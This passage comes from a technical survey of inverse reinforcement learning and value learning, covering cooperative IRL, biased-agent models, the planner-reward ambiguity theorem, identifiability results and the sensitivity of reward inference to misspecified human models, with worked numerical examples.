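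Finally, a system with a reward function can do better than the people it learned from. *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* uses chess as an example. A program that only imitates strong players may become slightly better than any of them by combining their best play. But to invent strategies no human has tried, a program needs something like a reward for winning and a way to search for moves that earn it.

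### One task or everything a person values

Most of what people want is harder to define than winning at chess, and proposals to learn it differ greatly in how much of it they aim to learn. *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning* describes two extremes. A narrow learner works out that someone is trying to schedule an appointment and helps her do it. An ambitious learner works out what she wants in the very long term, well enough to keep pursuing her goals if she died tomorrow. If humanity disappeared, such a learner could rebuild the kind of civilisation that people would have wanted.

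A narrow learner can work with a crude model of the human. Someone who opens her calendar and looks up her dentist's number almost certainly wants an appointment, and she will notice if the assistant books the wrong day. The assistant doesn't need to know how much she values her dental health compared with her career. An ambitious learner might pursue quite different subgoals from hers for months or years because it infers that they serve her better, and she would find it hard to tell whether it had inferred her values correctly.

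The early IRL experiments were all narrow. Abbeel and Ng's apprentice learned a driving style, and the Pittsburgh model learned which roads taxi drivers prefer. Alignment researchers hoped the same method would extend to everything people care about.

### Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

Stuart Russell, who had posed the inverse problem in 1998, was the best-known advocate of using it to learn human values. He and three colleagues, led by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, thought that standard IRL had two flaws for this purpose. One, which is easy to fix, is that the robot adopts the human's goals as its own. If it learns from a person's behaviour that she wants coffee in the morning, it should try to get coffee for her rather than for itself.

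IRL's other flaw is that it treats the robot as a passive observer of someone who acts as if the robot were not there. Watching a person make coffee efficiently is a poor way to learn how to make it. A person who wanted the robot to learn would show it where she keeps the spare beans and what to do if the pot is left on the heat too long, and the robot would ask questions and try making a cup itself.

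Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore defined cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) as a game with two players, a human H and a robot R. At every step, both players receive the reward

R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ)

where s is the state, aᴴ and aᴿ are their actions, and θ describes the human's preferences. Only the human knows θ. The robot starts with a prior over its possible values and updates this as it watches her. Because the robot's payoff is her reward, it gains by learning about θ and she gains by teaching it, although nothing in the definition mentions learning or teaching.

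The paper's main example is about making office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. The human goes first and makes two items. The robot watches, and then makes either 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so that she likes staples slightly more. If she acts as though she were alone, she makes two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that expects this behaviour and starts with a uniform prior over θ learns only that θ is below 0.5. Its average estimate is 0.25, so it makes 90 staples, which are worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each instead, she gets 1, but the robot infers that she is indifferent and makes 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.02 in her own turn and gains 4.1 in the robot's.

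The same reasoning holds whenever she is close to indifferent. Making one of each leads to an outcome worth 51, while making two paperclips leads to 92 paperclips, worth 92θ. So she should make one of each for any θ between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55. Someone acting as if alone would make one of each only when θ is exactly 0.5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that acting as if alone is not, in general, the best way to teach a robot, even one that assumes its teacher acts this way.

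They also ran simulations in which a human steered a robot around a grid and the robot, using maximum-entropy IRL, then had to navigate to the places she liked. A demonstrator who maximised her reward went straight to the best place and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the grid, while an instructive demonstrator visited the other good places too. Over 500 random reward functions, with either 3 or 10 features, the robot's regret was significantly lower after instructive demonstrations. It was lowest when the robot modelled her choices as somewhat noisy. A robot that models them as random learns nothing from watching, and one that models them as perfect cannot distinguish between the many reward functions that share the same best path.

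These demonstrators were algorithms, so the results show what good teaching could achieve, not how people teach. The best strategies for the game also require both players to coordinate in advance, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that nobody can program a person to follow her half of the plan. A more basic difficulty for learning human values is that the human in the game knows her own θ and acts well on it. The commuter who has never looked at the timetable can't teach a robot that the other route would suit her better. CIRL replaces the model of a person acting alone with a model of a person teaching, but that model still has to be roughly right.

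### The easy goal inference problem

A good teacher makes up for a shortage of data, but Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, asked what would remain of the problem if data were unlimited. He imagined having a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, along with unlimited computing power. He called using these to find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants the "easy goal inference problem". He considered it wide open, and still very hard even when the person makes fairly simple decisions in a toy world.

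The table alone does not contain the answer. It would include what the commuter does after a friend shows her the timetable, which is perhaps to start changing trains, and what she does after a month of car advertisements, which is perhaps to buy a car. Both are responses to new information. To treat the first as the correction of a mistake and the second as the result of manipulation, we need a view from outside the table about which influences improve her choices.

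Christiano argues that greater accuracy, which improves most machine learning models, is not enough to improve on a person's choices. A perfectly accurate model of the commuter would take the direct train every morning, exactly as she does. To choose better than she does, a system has to discard some of her behaviour and keep the rest, and the model of her errors determines which parts it discards. Christiano therefore calls the error model "the main affair" rather than an afterthought.

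We can't find the right error model by improving predictions, and Christiano doubted that anyone could write it down either. The models in use, such as the Boltzmann formula, were very simple, but human decisions come from many interacting processes that evolution shaped. If we asked what the brain as a whole is optimising, the most likely answer would be something like reproductive success, which is not what we want to know. He thought a model of how people depart from the rational pursuit of fixed goals would be no easier to write than a complete model of human behaviour. He suspected that progress in cognitive science was more likely to show that the question was badly defined than to answer it.

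He thought IRL could be useful in a narrow domain such as driving from one place to another, where people behave roughly rationally and a simple error model is about right. He expected these assumptions to fail for designing a city or running a company, and urged more theoretical work on the difficulty.

In a comment on Christiano's essay, one reader suggests that the system could get round the problem by trying to preserve a person's ability to choose for herself when her preference is unclear, even if this satisfies her preferences less well. This is a sensible precaution, but the system needs a way to recognise the unclear cases. An observer is likely to get the commuter's preference wrong because it looks clear from her behaviour.

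The table may also not describe a single set of values. In the discussion under *What is ambitious value learning?*, a reader objects that different life experiences would make someone a different person who wanted different things. The essay's author suggests starting from the person as she is today, with her actual memories, and asking only what she would do from now on. This fixes a starting point but does not settle what she values if her goals would still depend on which persuasive argument she happened to hear first.

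### Inferring preferences with the biases built in

If the error model is what matters, one response is to build a better one. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, did this for two common failings, false beliefs and giving in to temptation. They modelled temptation as hyperbolic discounting, in which an outcome worth U after a delay of d steps currently counts for

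U / (1 + kd)

where k measures how impatient the person is. With k = 1 and time in days, $100 now beats $110 tomorrow, which counts for only $55. But $110 in 31 days beats $100 in 30 days. When the thirtieth day comes, the person changes her mind and takes the $100.

Earlier IRL instead discounted rewards by powers of γ, and under that discounting waiting never reverses a preference of this kind. Evans and colleagues call a person who does not expect such a reversal "Naive" and one who does "Sophisticated".

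Their example is a walk to lunch on a small grid. Suppose a meal at a vegetarian café is worth 10 and a donut is worth 4, with k = 1. The café is seven steps away, and the shortest path passes a donut shop after five steps. Another branch of the donut shop is four steps away in a different direction.

Alice is Naive. At the start, the café is worth 10/8 = 1.25 to her and the nearer donut shop 4/5 = 0.8, so she sets out for the café. When she reaches the door of the donut shop on her path, a donut is worth its full 4, while the café, two steps further, is worth only 10/3 ≈ 3.3. She goes in and eats a donut.

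Beth has the same preferences but is Sophisticated. She knows where Alice's path would end, so she takes a nine-step detour that avoids the shop. From her starting point, the detour has a value of 10/10 = 1, which is better than either donut.

An observer who assumes Alice acts optimally can't explain her walk. If she preferred donuts, she would have gone to the nearer donut shop, and if she preferred the café, she would have kept walking. A Boltzmann model has to treat part of the walk as a random slip. The model that allows for temptation can explain the whole walk, and it also bounds how much she values the café. With these numbers, the café must be worth more than 6.4, or she would have gone to the nearer donut shop, and less than 12, or she would have walked past the one on her path.

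Evans and colleagues' program modelled many possible agents, which differed in their beliefs, utilities, impatience and level of noise, and in whether they were Naive, Sophisticated or did not discount at all. It started from uniform priors over a limited range and computed how probable each agent was, given the observed walk. Often several explanations remained plausible. If Beth's detour passes a closed noodle shop, for example, she might be avoiding temptation, or she might have wanted noodles and not known the shop was closed.

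To check whether these inferences were reasonable, the researchers showed similar walks to people. In the first experiment, 120 participants knew that the walker had accurate information, and they had already seen the walker go to the café twice. They gave the highest ratings to explanations in which Alice gave in to temptation and Beth avoided it.

In the second experiment, 31 people explained a walk like Alice's and 40 explained one like Beth's, in their own words and without this background. This time they mentioned false beliefs and simple preferences more often than temptation. For example, Alice might not have known about the nearer branch, or might have preferred the further one. The model's top three explanations for each walk were the same as people's. Temptation scored lower in the model because that explanation works only if the utilities fall within a narrow range, such as 6.4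 to 12 in the example above.

The third experiment tested whether the most frequent choice has to be the preferred one. A walker ended up at the donut chain twice and reached the café once, by the long detour. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that the walker preferred the café, and 54% of 50 participants thought so. A model without temptation inferred a preference for donuts. The agreement is suggestive, but the margin of error on the 54% was 7 points, so people may have been evenly split.

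The walkers were fictional, so nobody could compare the inferred preferences with real ones. The experiments show that the model's inferences about temptation somewhat resemble people's, and Evans and colleagues wanted future work to find a better standard than human judgement. Their program could account for only the biases they had given it. It would still classify a walker who went to the donut shop out of habit, or to meet someone, as tempted, misinformed, fond of donuts or choosing partly at random.

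### Actions, information and plans

Owain Evans returned to this weakness in an essay he wrote with Jacob Steinhardt. They list three things about a person that an observer might misread, and a small mistake about any of them can produce a large error about the person's values.

The first is which actions she can take. An observer who wrongly thinks she could have done something may infer that she strongly wanted to avoid it. It can also be unclear whether a movement is an action. If someone attacks a pilot and he hits back by reflex, the blow may be no evidence of what he values, but software that labels it as an action will treat it as a choice.

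An observer can just as easily infer the wrong values by misjudging what a person knows or remembers. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, an observer who assumes she knew it was closed infers that she likes walking. An observer whose model doesn't account for forgetting may infer that a man who keeps forgetting his password enjoys resetting it.

Long-term plans cause a different problem, because an observer may see only part of them. Suppose a person does a boring task for 99 days to achieve something important on the hundredth. A model in which she simply enjoys boring tasks predicts her behaviour correctly on 99% of days. A model that includes her real goal could reach 100%, but if it is slightly wrong about how she pursues that goal, its accuracy may fall below 99%. Someone who chose the more accurate model would then choose the one that is badly wrong about her values.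 That model would also predict that she would carry on with the boring task if offered a short cut.

Steinhardt and Evans consider the objection that the details of a person's behaviour would reveal her motives. Someone who studies for an exam behaves differently from someone who reads textbooks for fun, so the correct model should eventually make better predictions. They reply that similar expectations have failed before. Linguistic theory describes sentences as trees, yet the language models that predicted text best treated it essentially as a sequence of words. This example is a reason for caution but doesn't refute the objection, since an observer with enough detail may still be able to tell the motives apart.

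In the worked example, a woman has nine days to write a paper. Writing it is tedious, with a utility of −1, and she later receives a reward of R, less a tiny penalty for each day she delays. A rational person writes the paper on the first day or not at all. A Naive hyperbolic discounter may put it off and still write it later. Suppose that k = 1, R = 2.4 and the reward comes one day after the work. Writing today then has a discounted value of −1 + 2.4/2 = 0.2, and writing tomorrow has a value of −1/2 + 2.4/3 = 0.3, so she puts it off. She makes the same comparison each day until the ninth, when the only alternative is not writing the paper. That has a value of 0, so she writes it.

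Steinhardt and Evans simulated two Bayesian observers of a person who puts off writing a paper until the last day. The first observer modelled her as optimal apart from random noise. After six days of waiting, it assigned a very high probability to the paper being worth less to her than the effort of writing it. When she wrote the paper on the last day, its estimate returned roughly to where it had started, because it could now explain her behaviour only as very noisy. The second observer allowed for hyperbolic discounting and never assigned a high probability to her not caring about the paper. A helper relying on the first observer's estimate on day six might have removed the paper from her calendar.

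In this case the better human model also makes better predictions, so an observer could learn to prefer it. Steinhardt and Evans give another example in which prediction does not help. Bob is a long-term smoker who would keep smoking even if a perfectly effective treatment existed, perhaps because he is in denial about the risks or thinks he would inevitably start again. The theory that Bob values smoking predicts his behaviour in a wide range of circumstances, but most of us would still not want a machine assistant to keep offering him cigarettes. We think of him as addicted because of what we know about addiction and what people generally care about, and Steinhardt and Evans doubt that anyone can easily write this knowledge down as formal assumptions.

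One suggested link between behaviour and values is that people's decisions may be closer to what they really value when they have taken more time, consulted experts or tried out the options first. A system could then aim to predict what someone would choose after such reflection. This is promising where people agree on what counts as good reflection, but that agreement is itself part of a model of humans.

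### Splitting a policy into a planner and a reward

The 2017 essay *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* examines how much of the human model an observer could learn from behaviour alone. It starts with a machine that has two buttons. The machine presses the first button repeatedly until an outsider flips a switch, then presses the second. Each further flip makes it change buttons again.

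We know everything about how this machine works, but its program fits three descriptions of what it wants equally well. It may want to press the first button, in which case the switch forces it to act against its wishes. It may want to press the second, in which case the switch removes a constraint that was stopping it. Or the switch may change which button it enjoys pressing.

In 2018, Mindermann and Armstrong, in *Occam’s razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, turned this puzzle into a theorem about people. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which takes a reward function and produces a policy. The planner is a human model that contains all her skill, ignorance and bias. An observer who knows her policy π is looking for a pair that satisfies

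p(R) = π

Many pairs do. Mindermann and Armstrong pick out three that they call degenerate:

- A rational planner, with a reward of 1 for whatever she actually does in each state and 0 for anything else.
- An anti-rational planner, which always picks the worst action, with a reward of −1 for whatever she does and 0 for anything else.
- A planner that ignores rewards and always produces π, with a reward of 0 for everything.

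All three fit the commuter's mornings perfectly. A helper who believed the first would keep booking the direct train, and one who believed the second would try to stop her from taking it. Under the third, his actions would make no difference. The planner that ignores rewards is also compatible with any other reward function, so the policy alone can't rule out any reward function.

This ambiguity is worse than the one Ng and Russell found. An observer can remove much of that one by watching an optimal demonstrator in enough different environments. Here the observer already knows what the person would do in every state, so watching more would add no information.

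If a reward function and a planner together fit the behaviour, reversing both gives another pair that fits. For example, under the rewards given at the start, the commuter's habit of going direct is the worst policy available to her, but it becomes the best if we reverse the sign of every reward. So either she wants to save time and is choosing as badly as possible, or she dislikes every journey, the fast one most of all, and is choosing perfectly.

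A helper who cannot rule out such reversals has no safe policy. For any policy he follows, the regret under R and the regret under −R add up to the gap between the best and worst possible values under R:

regret under R + regret under −R = max J − min J

At least one of them must therefore be half the gap or more. Mindermann and Armstrong take this result from earlier work on corrupted reward signals. It means that a helper who assumes nothing about the planner risks at least half of the greatest possible regret, whatever he does.

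### Why simplicity does not settle it

Scientists usually prefer the simplest of the hypotheses that fit their data, but the 2018 paper shows that this preference does not eliminate the degenerate pairs. The result is surprising because the pairs look contrived.

Mindermann and Armstrong measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it, known as its Kolmogorov complexity. Suppose we have the shortest program for the simplest pair that fits the person's behaviour. We add an instruction to apply the planner to the reward function, which produces her policy π. A few more lines can then turn π into a degenerate pair. To get the rational one, for example, we define a reward that is 1 when the action matches π and 0 otherwise, and a planner that picks the action with the highest reward. The extra lines are short, and their length does not depend on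 how complicated the person is. If K stands for complexity and c for the length of these additions, then

K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(simplest pair that fits) + c

So the degenerate pairs are always among the simplest. The mirror image of any pair only adds two minus signs to the original, so it is about as simple.

All this depends on the programming language, because someone could design one in which the right pair had a one-character name and everything else was extremely long. Mindermann and Armstrong therefore restrict their result to "reasonable" languages, in which reversing a sign or searching for a maximum takes little code.

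They also conjecture that the right pair, the one that matches our considered judgements about what a person wants and where she goes wrong, is much more complex than the degenerate ones. They point out that the right pair has to specify the exact size of every bias. In one well-known experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The right pair would have to account for such differences. Judgements about rationality also vary between cultures, between people, and even within one person after hearing a new argument, so picking one set of judgements takes additional information. Nobody has yet found a simple procedure for extracting a person's values from her behaviour, although people have studied human rationality for thousands of years.

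These arguments make it plausible that the right pair is very complex, but the conjecture requires it to be more complex than the simplest description of human behaviour, which is also very complex. The shortest program that prints a long table of tides probably computes them from the movements of the sun and moon, even though this program contains information that the table lacks, such as what the tides would be if the moon were closer. Similarly, the shortest program that reproduces a person's behaviour might apply a biased planner to her real reward function. The degenerate pairs would then be slightly more complex than the right pair, so a strict preference for simplicity would select the right one.

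Relying on this would be risky because the brain may have no part that corresponds to a reward function, in which case the shortest program for someone's behaviour need not contain a planner and a reward. Even if it does, the right pair might be only a few characters shorter than its mirror image, and the choice of programming language could reverse which is shorter. In a language with a short command for finding the smallest number in a list but none for the largest, a person who minimises penalties is simpler to describe than one who maximises rewards.

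### Modest assumptions about people

Mindermann and Armstrong say that their result is no reason for despair. People judge each other's wishes and mistakes all the time, and they often agree. The theorem applies to human observers too, so people must share assumptions that they did not learn by observing behaviour. Mindermann and Armstrong call these normative assumptions, and hope that a small set of them would let a system infer the rest from enough data.

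Evans and colleagues had already relied on an assumption about how people choose. Every agent in their program tends to choose whatever it values most at that moment, which ruled out the possibility that Alice hates donuts and eats them for that reason. *Future directions for ambitious value learning* likewise lists writing down a specific model of human mistakes as one way forward. Other researchers let a system learn the planner, starting from a noisily rational one and adjusting it to fit a person's behaviour. Mindermann and Armstrong call this a promising first try.

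The theorem shows that some assumptions are necessary and that observation cannot supply them. It does not show that these assumptions must be large or controversial. Even an assumption that seems safe can mislead, and Skalse and Abate later studied how much a slightly wrong one can distort the inferred reward.

An observer can infer the wrong values even by assuming only that people do better, by their own standards, than they would by choosing at random. Few people would dispute this assumption as a general claim, and it rules out a person who always picks the worst option. But the commuter's habit has a value of 4 under her true rewards, and tossing a coin each morning would give her about 4.5. An observer who applied the assumption to her mornings would reject the true explanation and accept one with reversed rewards, in which she dislikes fast journeys.

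He would do better to apply it to her life as a whole. If she also walks quickly, joins the shortest queue and leaves meetings as soon as she can, then most of her behaviour suggests that she wants to save time, and the direct train was probably a mistake. But to infer this, he has to assume that a minute saved on the train is worth about as much to her as a minute saved in a queue, and she may like sitting on trains.

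## 2016–2024: How errors in the human model become errors in the reward

Even an observer with the right human model and unlimited data may not find out what a person wants. Suppose he knows that the commuter is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1 and sees her take the direct train on 38% of mornings. He can infer that the route with a change is better for her by 0.5. Her true rewards (2 for the direct train, 3 for the route with a change and 0 for waiting) produce that gap, but so would rewards of 2, 2.6 and 2, which would make waiting as pleasant as the direct train.

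### Watching one person in several environments

Now suppose the railway starts holding the connecting train, so that she can no longer miss it. With her true rewards, the gap between the routes grows to 1 and she takes the direct train on 27% of mornings. With the rival rewards, the gap would grow only to 0.6 and she would take it on 35%. If r_d, r_c and r_w are the rewards for the direct train, the change and the wait, the two gaps give two equations:

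(r_c + 0.2r_w)/1.2 − r_d = 0.5, when she misses the connection with probability 0.4

r_c − r_d = 1, when she cannot miss it

Together they imply that r_c = r_d + 1 and r_w = r_d − 2. The observer now knows the three rewards up to a shared additive constant, which does not affect which policy is best.

In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) considered two demonstrators who follow the maximum causal entropy model and share a reward function, but have different discount rates or live in environments with different transition probabilities. They proved that if the two decision problems differ in a suitable way, at most one reward function fits both demonstrators, up to a constant. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) replaces their condition with one on the rank of a matrix, which an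 observer can easily check, and shows that the new condition is necessary. It also describes cases in which the data leave the reward ambiguous but still determine the best policy in a new environment.

A demonstrator who always chooses optimally reveals less, because her choices show which option is better but not by how much. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) let the observer choose the environments. In a simple version of the idea, the woman's favourite place has a reward of 1 and her least favourite a reward of 0. To find the garden's reward, the observer offers her either the garden for certain or an even chance of her favourite and least favourite places. If she takes the gamble, the garden is worth less than ½, and the next gamble can offer a ¼ chance of her favourite place. Each choice halves the range, so ten choices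 locate the garden's reward to within a thousandth. Amin and Singh proved that an observer who can create any transition probabilities needs only a logarithmic number of experiments to learn as much about the reward as is theoretically possible. An observer limited to a fixed list of environments does nearly as well, up to logarithmic factors, by choosing the most informative one each time.

A helper usually cannot choose which tasks he is given. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Amin, Nan Jiang and Singh studied a helper who acts for a person in one task after another. Whenever his policy is worse than hers by more than ε, she is surprised and shows him what she would have done. If n numbers describe her reward, each surprise gives him an inequality that those numbers must satisfy. He always acts on a guess near the centre of the remaining possibilities, so each surprise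 rules out a substantial part of them. The number of surprises is then at most proportional to n² log(n/ε), even if an adversary picks the tasks. He may never learn how she feels about things that no task has involved, but he does not need that information for the tasks he has been given.

All of these results require a correct human model. Cao and colleagues' theorem offers a partial check, because if no reward function fits both environments, the model must be wrong. But the commuter who has never looked at the timetable will take the direct train both before and after the railway starts holding the connection. One reward function fits both choices, so the second environment makes the observer more confident in the wrong answer.

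### Learning the human model from data

Mindermann and Armstrong had shown that an observer cannot separate a person's reward from her way of planning by behaviour alone. Rohin Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference*, asked how much modest extra assumptions would help. They assumed that a person plans the same way across many tasks. They also assumed either that the observer already knows her reward in some of those tasks or that she is close to optimal.

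One approach replaces a formula for human behaviour, such as Boltzmann rationality, with a neural network that takes an environment and a reward function and produces a policy. When the rewards for some tasks are known, the observer trains the network to reproduce the demonstrator's behaviour in those tasks, then keeps the network fixed and searches for the rewards that best explain her behaviour elsewhere. When no rewards are known, he first trains the network to imitate an optimal planner, then adjusts the network and the rewards together to fit her behaviour.

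The tests used small grid worlds and simulated demonstrators with biases such as hyperbolic discounting, short-sightedness and overconfidence. Learning the planner could infer rewards more accurately than assuming the wrong planner. But the network only approximated planning, which lost more accuracy than learning the bias gained. Shah and colleagues concluded that, for the foreseeable future, systems would need some built-in knowledge of human biases as well as data.

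*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) also uses tasks with known rewards, but proposes to skip the human model and train a system to infer rewards directly from behaviour. This avoids having to specify how people err. The method still requires knowing what people want in the training tasks, and the mistakes people make in those tasks have to resemble the ones they make elsewhere. That may not hold, since a person may plan more carefully when playing a game for points than when travelling to work.

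In *Human Irrationality: Both Bad and Good for Reward Inference* (2021), Lawrence Chan, Andrew Critch and Anca Dragan compared many biases, representing each as a change to the equation that defines the value of an action. In their simulations, an observer who treated a systematically biased person as merely noisy could do worse than one who relied on his prior alone. An observer who modelled the bias correctly could learn more from her than from a perfectly rational person.

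Alice's walk to the donut shop shows how this can happen. Her bias makes her behaviour depend on how strongly she prefers the café, so an observer who understood her temptation could put both a lower and an upper limit on what the café was worth to her. If a rational walker passed the donut shop and went to the café, the observer would learn only that she preferred the café. But Alice's limits assume a particular degree of impatience, and a different degree would give different limits for the same walk.

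### A small error in the model and a large error in the reward

Nobody will have a perfect model of human behaviour, so it matters whether a nearly correct model gives a nearly correct reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, found that the answer depends on how the model is wrong.

They describe the reward by a list of numbers θ and assume that the data would determine θ uniquely if the human model were right. The observer chooses the θ that makes the observed actions most probable under his model. To measure the error in the model, they use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between what the person does and what the model predicts:

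KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(a) log(P(a)/Q(a)), with the sum over all actions a

This is zero when the person's probabilities P match the model's probabilities Q, and large when the model assigns near-zero probability to something she often does.

Their first result is that a divergence close to zero does not prevent a large error in θ. They give an example with a continuous choice, which we can picture as a shower dial with settings from 0 to 1. The reward for setting a is

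a^θ (1 − a)^(1 − θ)

so the best setting is θ itself. The observer sees a single shower with the dial at 0.9. He assumes that the person is Boltzmann-rational and infers a θ close to 1, meaning that she likes hot showers.

Now suppose that if θ is below 0.001, so that she wants an almost cold shower, she is a billion times more likely than the model predicts to choose a setting within an interval around 0.9 that is a trillionth of the dial wide. Otherwise she is Boltzmann-rational. This habit affects fewer than one shower in a thousand, and the KL divergence is only about 0.01. But given her habit, the setting the observer saw is far more probable if she wants a cold shower, so the best estimate of θ is close to 0.

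Hong and colleagues prove that a small error in the human model can cause a large error in the inferred reward in any problem with continuous actions, for any data set and any assumed model. For any limit on the divergence between the assumed model and the human's policy, however small, some human policy stays within the limit in every state and for every reward but leads to a squared error in θ of more than half the maximum. The observed actions are the most probable ones under that policy, so the error is not due to an unlucky sample.

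The proof takes the data as given and constructs a person whose habits affect exactly the recorded actions, whereas real people's habits do not depend on which actions an observer has recorded. Hong and colleagues add that these actions are "most probable" only in a technical sense, since the person almost never chooses anything close to them. The theorem therefore shows that a small divergence does not by itself guarantee a good estimate, but it does not show that bad estimates are common.

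### When the error stays in proportion

For a positive result, Hong and colleagues assume that both the true policy and the model are strongly log-concave in θ. For every state s, action a and pair of values θ and θ′,

log π(a | s; θ′) ≤ log π(a | s; θ) + g · (θ′ − θ) − (c/2)‖θ′ − θ‖²

where g is the gradient of log π at θ and c is a positive constant. In other words, the logarithm of an action's probability, as a function of θ, curves downwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount. An action therefore cannot be strong evidence for two distant values of θ but not for the values between them. The person with the shower habit violates this condition, because a setting of 0.9 is evidence for both a very low θ and a high one.

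Under this condition, if θ̃ is the observer's estimate and θ* is the estimate he would get from the true human model, then

E‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) · E[KL(true policy ‖ model)]

The average on the right covers only the states the person visits and only her true reward, so the model's errors for other states or rewards do not affect the bound. If c is 1 and the average divergence is 0.02, the squared error averages at most 0.04, which corresponds to an error of about 0.2. The bound on the squared error is proportional to the divergence, so halving the guaranteed error requires a divergence four times smaller.

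Hong and colleagues argue that log-concavity is often natural. If someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate better will not make her switch to vanilla. But they also give a navigation problem in which the condition fails. It can fail even for someone with no strange habits, such as a walker at a fork. The left path leads to a nearby bench and, much further on, to a safe route to the summit of a hill. The right path is a short cut to the summit, but it may be blocked. If she cares little about the summit, she goes left to the bench. If she cares moderately, she tries the short cut. If she cares a great deal, she goes left again to take the safe route. A left turn is therefore evidence that she cares either very little or very much, and a small error in the observer's model of her could lead the observer to choose the wrong one.

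They also apply the theorem to two specific biases. If the model has the wrong discount rate, the average divergence is at most

2|A|R_max · |γ̃ − γ*| / ((1 − γ̃)(1 − γ*))

where |A| is the number of actions, R_max is the largest possible reward, and γ̃ and γ* are the assumed and true discount rates. The bound for wrong beliefs about transition probabilities has a similar form. Both shrink to zero with the error, but they can be very loose. With two actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount rates of 0.90 and 0.89, the bound is about 3.6. A model could have a divergence that large if it gave a probability of under 3% to something the person always does.

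The experimental results are more encouraging than these figures. In three grid worlds, a simulated person could head for a goal of unknown value or settle for a nearer stopping place worth 1, while trying to avoid lava. She moved in an unintended direction 30% of the time. She underestimated this risk in one set of tests and was short-sighted in another. In both, the error in the inferred reward grew at most in proportion to the divergence. The same was true in Lunar Lander, a video game about landing a spacecraft, where the reward depended on the unknown position of the landing pad. The simulated pilots either misjudged the effect of their engines or had not finished learning to fly.

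Hong and colleagues then asked ten people to play a version of Lunar Lander. Many of them did not allow enough for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a policy to imitate the ten players and treated it as the true human policy. They tested models that mixed this policy with near-optimal play in different proportions. Models that contained more human behaviour located the landing pad more accurately.

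This is good evidence that small errors are often harmless when the observer has only one number to infer, but weaker evidence about learning what people value in general. The models improved by including more and more of the correct answer, whereas a psychologist's models may improve in some respects and get worse in others. The experimenters also knew where the pad was, so they could measure the error.

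### When two reward functions count as the same

Skalse and Abate criticise Hong and colleagues for measuring error by the distance between reward parameters. An observer who infers rewards that are all a thousand times too large is very far from the true parameters, but decisions based on those rewards are still right. When the true rewards are tiny, an observer can get all their signs wrong, and so every decision wrong, while staying very close to the true parameters. Skalse and Abate also object that Hong and colleagues assume only one reward function fits the data best and leave open whether log-concavity usually holds.

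They suggest two ways for reward functions to count as equivalent. The looser one requires them to have the same optimal policies. The stricter one requires them to rank all policies in the same order, including the bad ones. Two reward functions have the same ranking exactly when we can get from one to the other by three kinds of change:

- multiplying every reward by the same positive number;
- potential shaping, as in the example of the garden and the house;
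- changing how an action's reward depends on what happens next, while keeping its average the same.

As an example of the last kind, the commuter's reward for changing trains could be 3 every time, or 5 when she makes the connection and 0 when she misses it. She makes it with probability 0.6, so the average is 3 either way.

To measure how far apart two reward functions are, Skalse and Abate use a family of distances called STARC metrics, short for "standardised reward comparison". The standard version first removes the effects of shaping and of the choice between rewards with the same average, by replacing each reward function with the smallest one that differs from it only in those ways. It then scales the results to length 1 and takes half the distance between them. For a single choice between drinks, the first step amounts to subtracting the average reward. Suppose the true rewards for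 coffee, tea and water are 3, 2 and 1:

| Inferred rewards (coffee, tea, water) | Distance from the true rewards |
|---|---|
| 30, 20, 10 | 0 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 0.5 |
| 2, 2, 2 | 0.5 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 1 |

A distance of 0 means that the rankings are the same, and a distance of 1 means that they are exactly opposite.

The distance also limits how much a person can lose. Suppose R₁ is her true reward function and a helper, guided by R₂, replaces policy π₁ with a policy π₂ that R₂ ranks at least as high. Then

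J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U · (max J₁ − min J₁) · d(R₁, R₂)

for some constant U that depends on the environment. There is also a lower bound of the same form, since for any two reward functions some replacement that R₂ approves causes a loss at least proportional to the distance. Any other distance with both properties agrees with this one up to constant factors.

This is a strict standard. In the second row of the table, the inferred rewards put tea and water in the wrong order, so their distance from the truth is as large as if the observer had concluded that she doesn't care what she drinks. But a helper who follows them will bring her coffee, which is what she wants, and will make a mistake only when the coffee runs out.

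### Which errors the standard models tolerate

Skalse and Abate write f for the human model that the observer assumes and g for the way the person really turns rewards into behaviour. The observer sees the policy g(R) and infers some reward function R′ for which f(R′) = g(R). The assumed model f is ε-robust to misspecification with g if four conditions hold:

1. Whenever f(R′) = g(R), the distance between R′ and R is at most ε.
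2. Whenever f(R′) = f(R), the distance between R′ and R is at most ε, so f would have worked if it had been true.
3. Every policy that g can produce is also possible under f.
4. f and g are different.

In their first paper on the subject, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Skalse and Abate used the two kinds of equivalence instead of a distance. They found that a model that assumes optimality tolerates no misspecification. An observer who uses such a model takes even a person's mistakes to be her best choices, which makes the result less surprising.

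The Boltzmann model tolerates much more. Suppose a person takes every available action at least occasionally, but in each situation takes the best ones most often. Even if her mistakes do not otherwise follow the Boltzmann formula, an observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality will infer a reward function with the right optimal policies. This is because the actions she takes most often in each situation are optimal under the reward function he infers. A helper who relies on this guarantee can do better than a person who makes occasional mistakes. The guarantee does not cover the commuter who usually takes the worse train.

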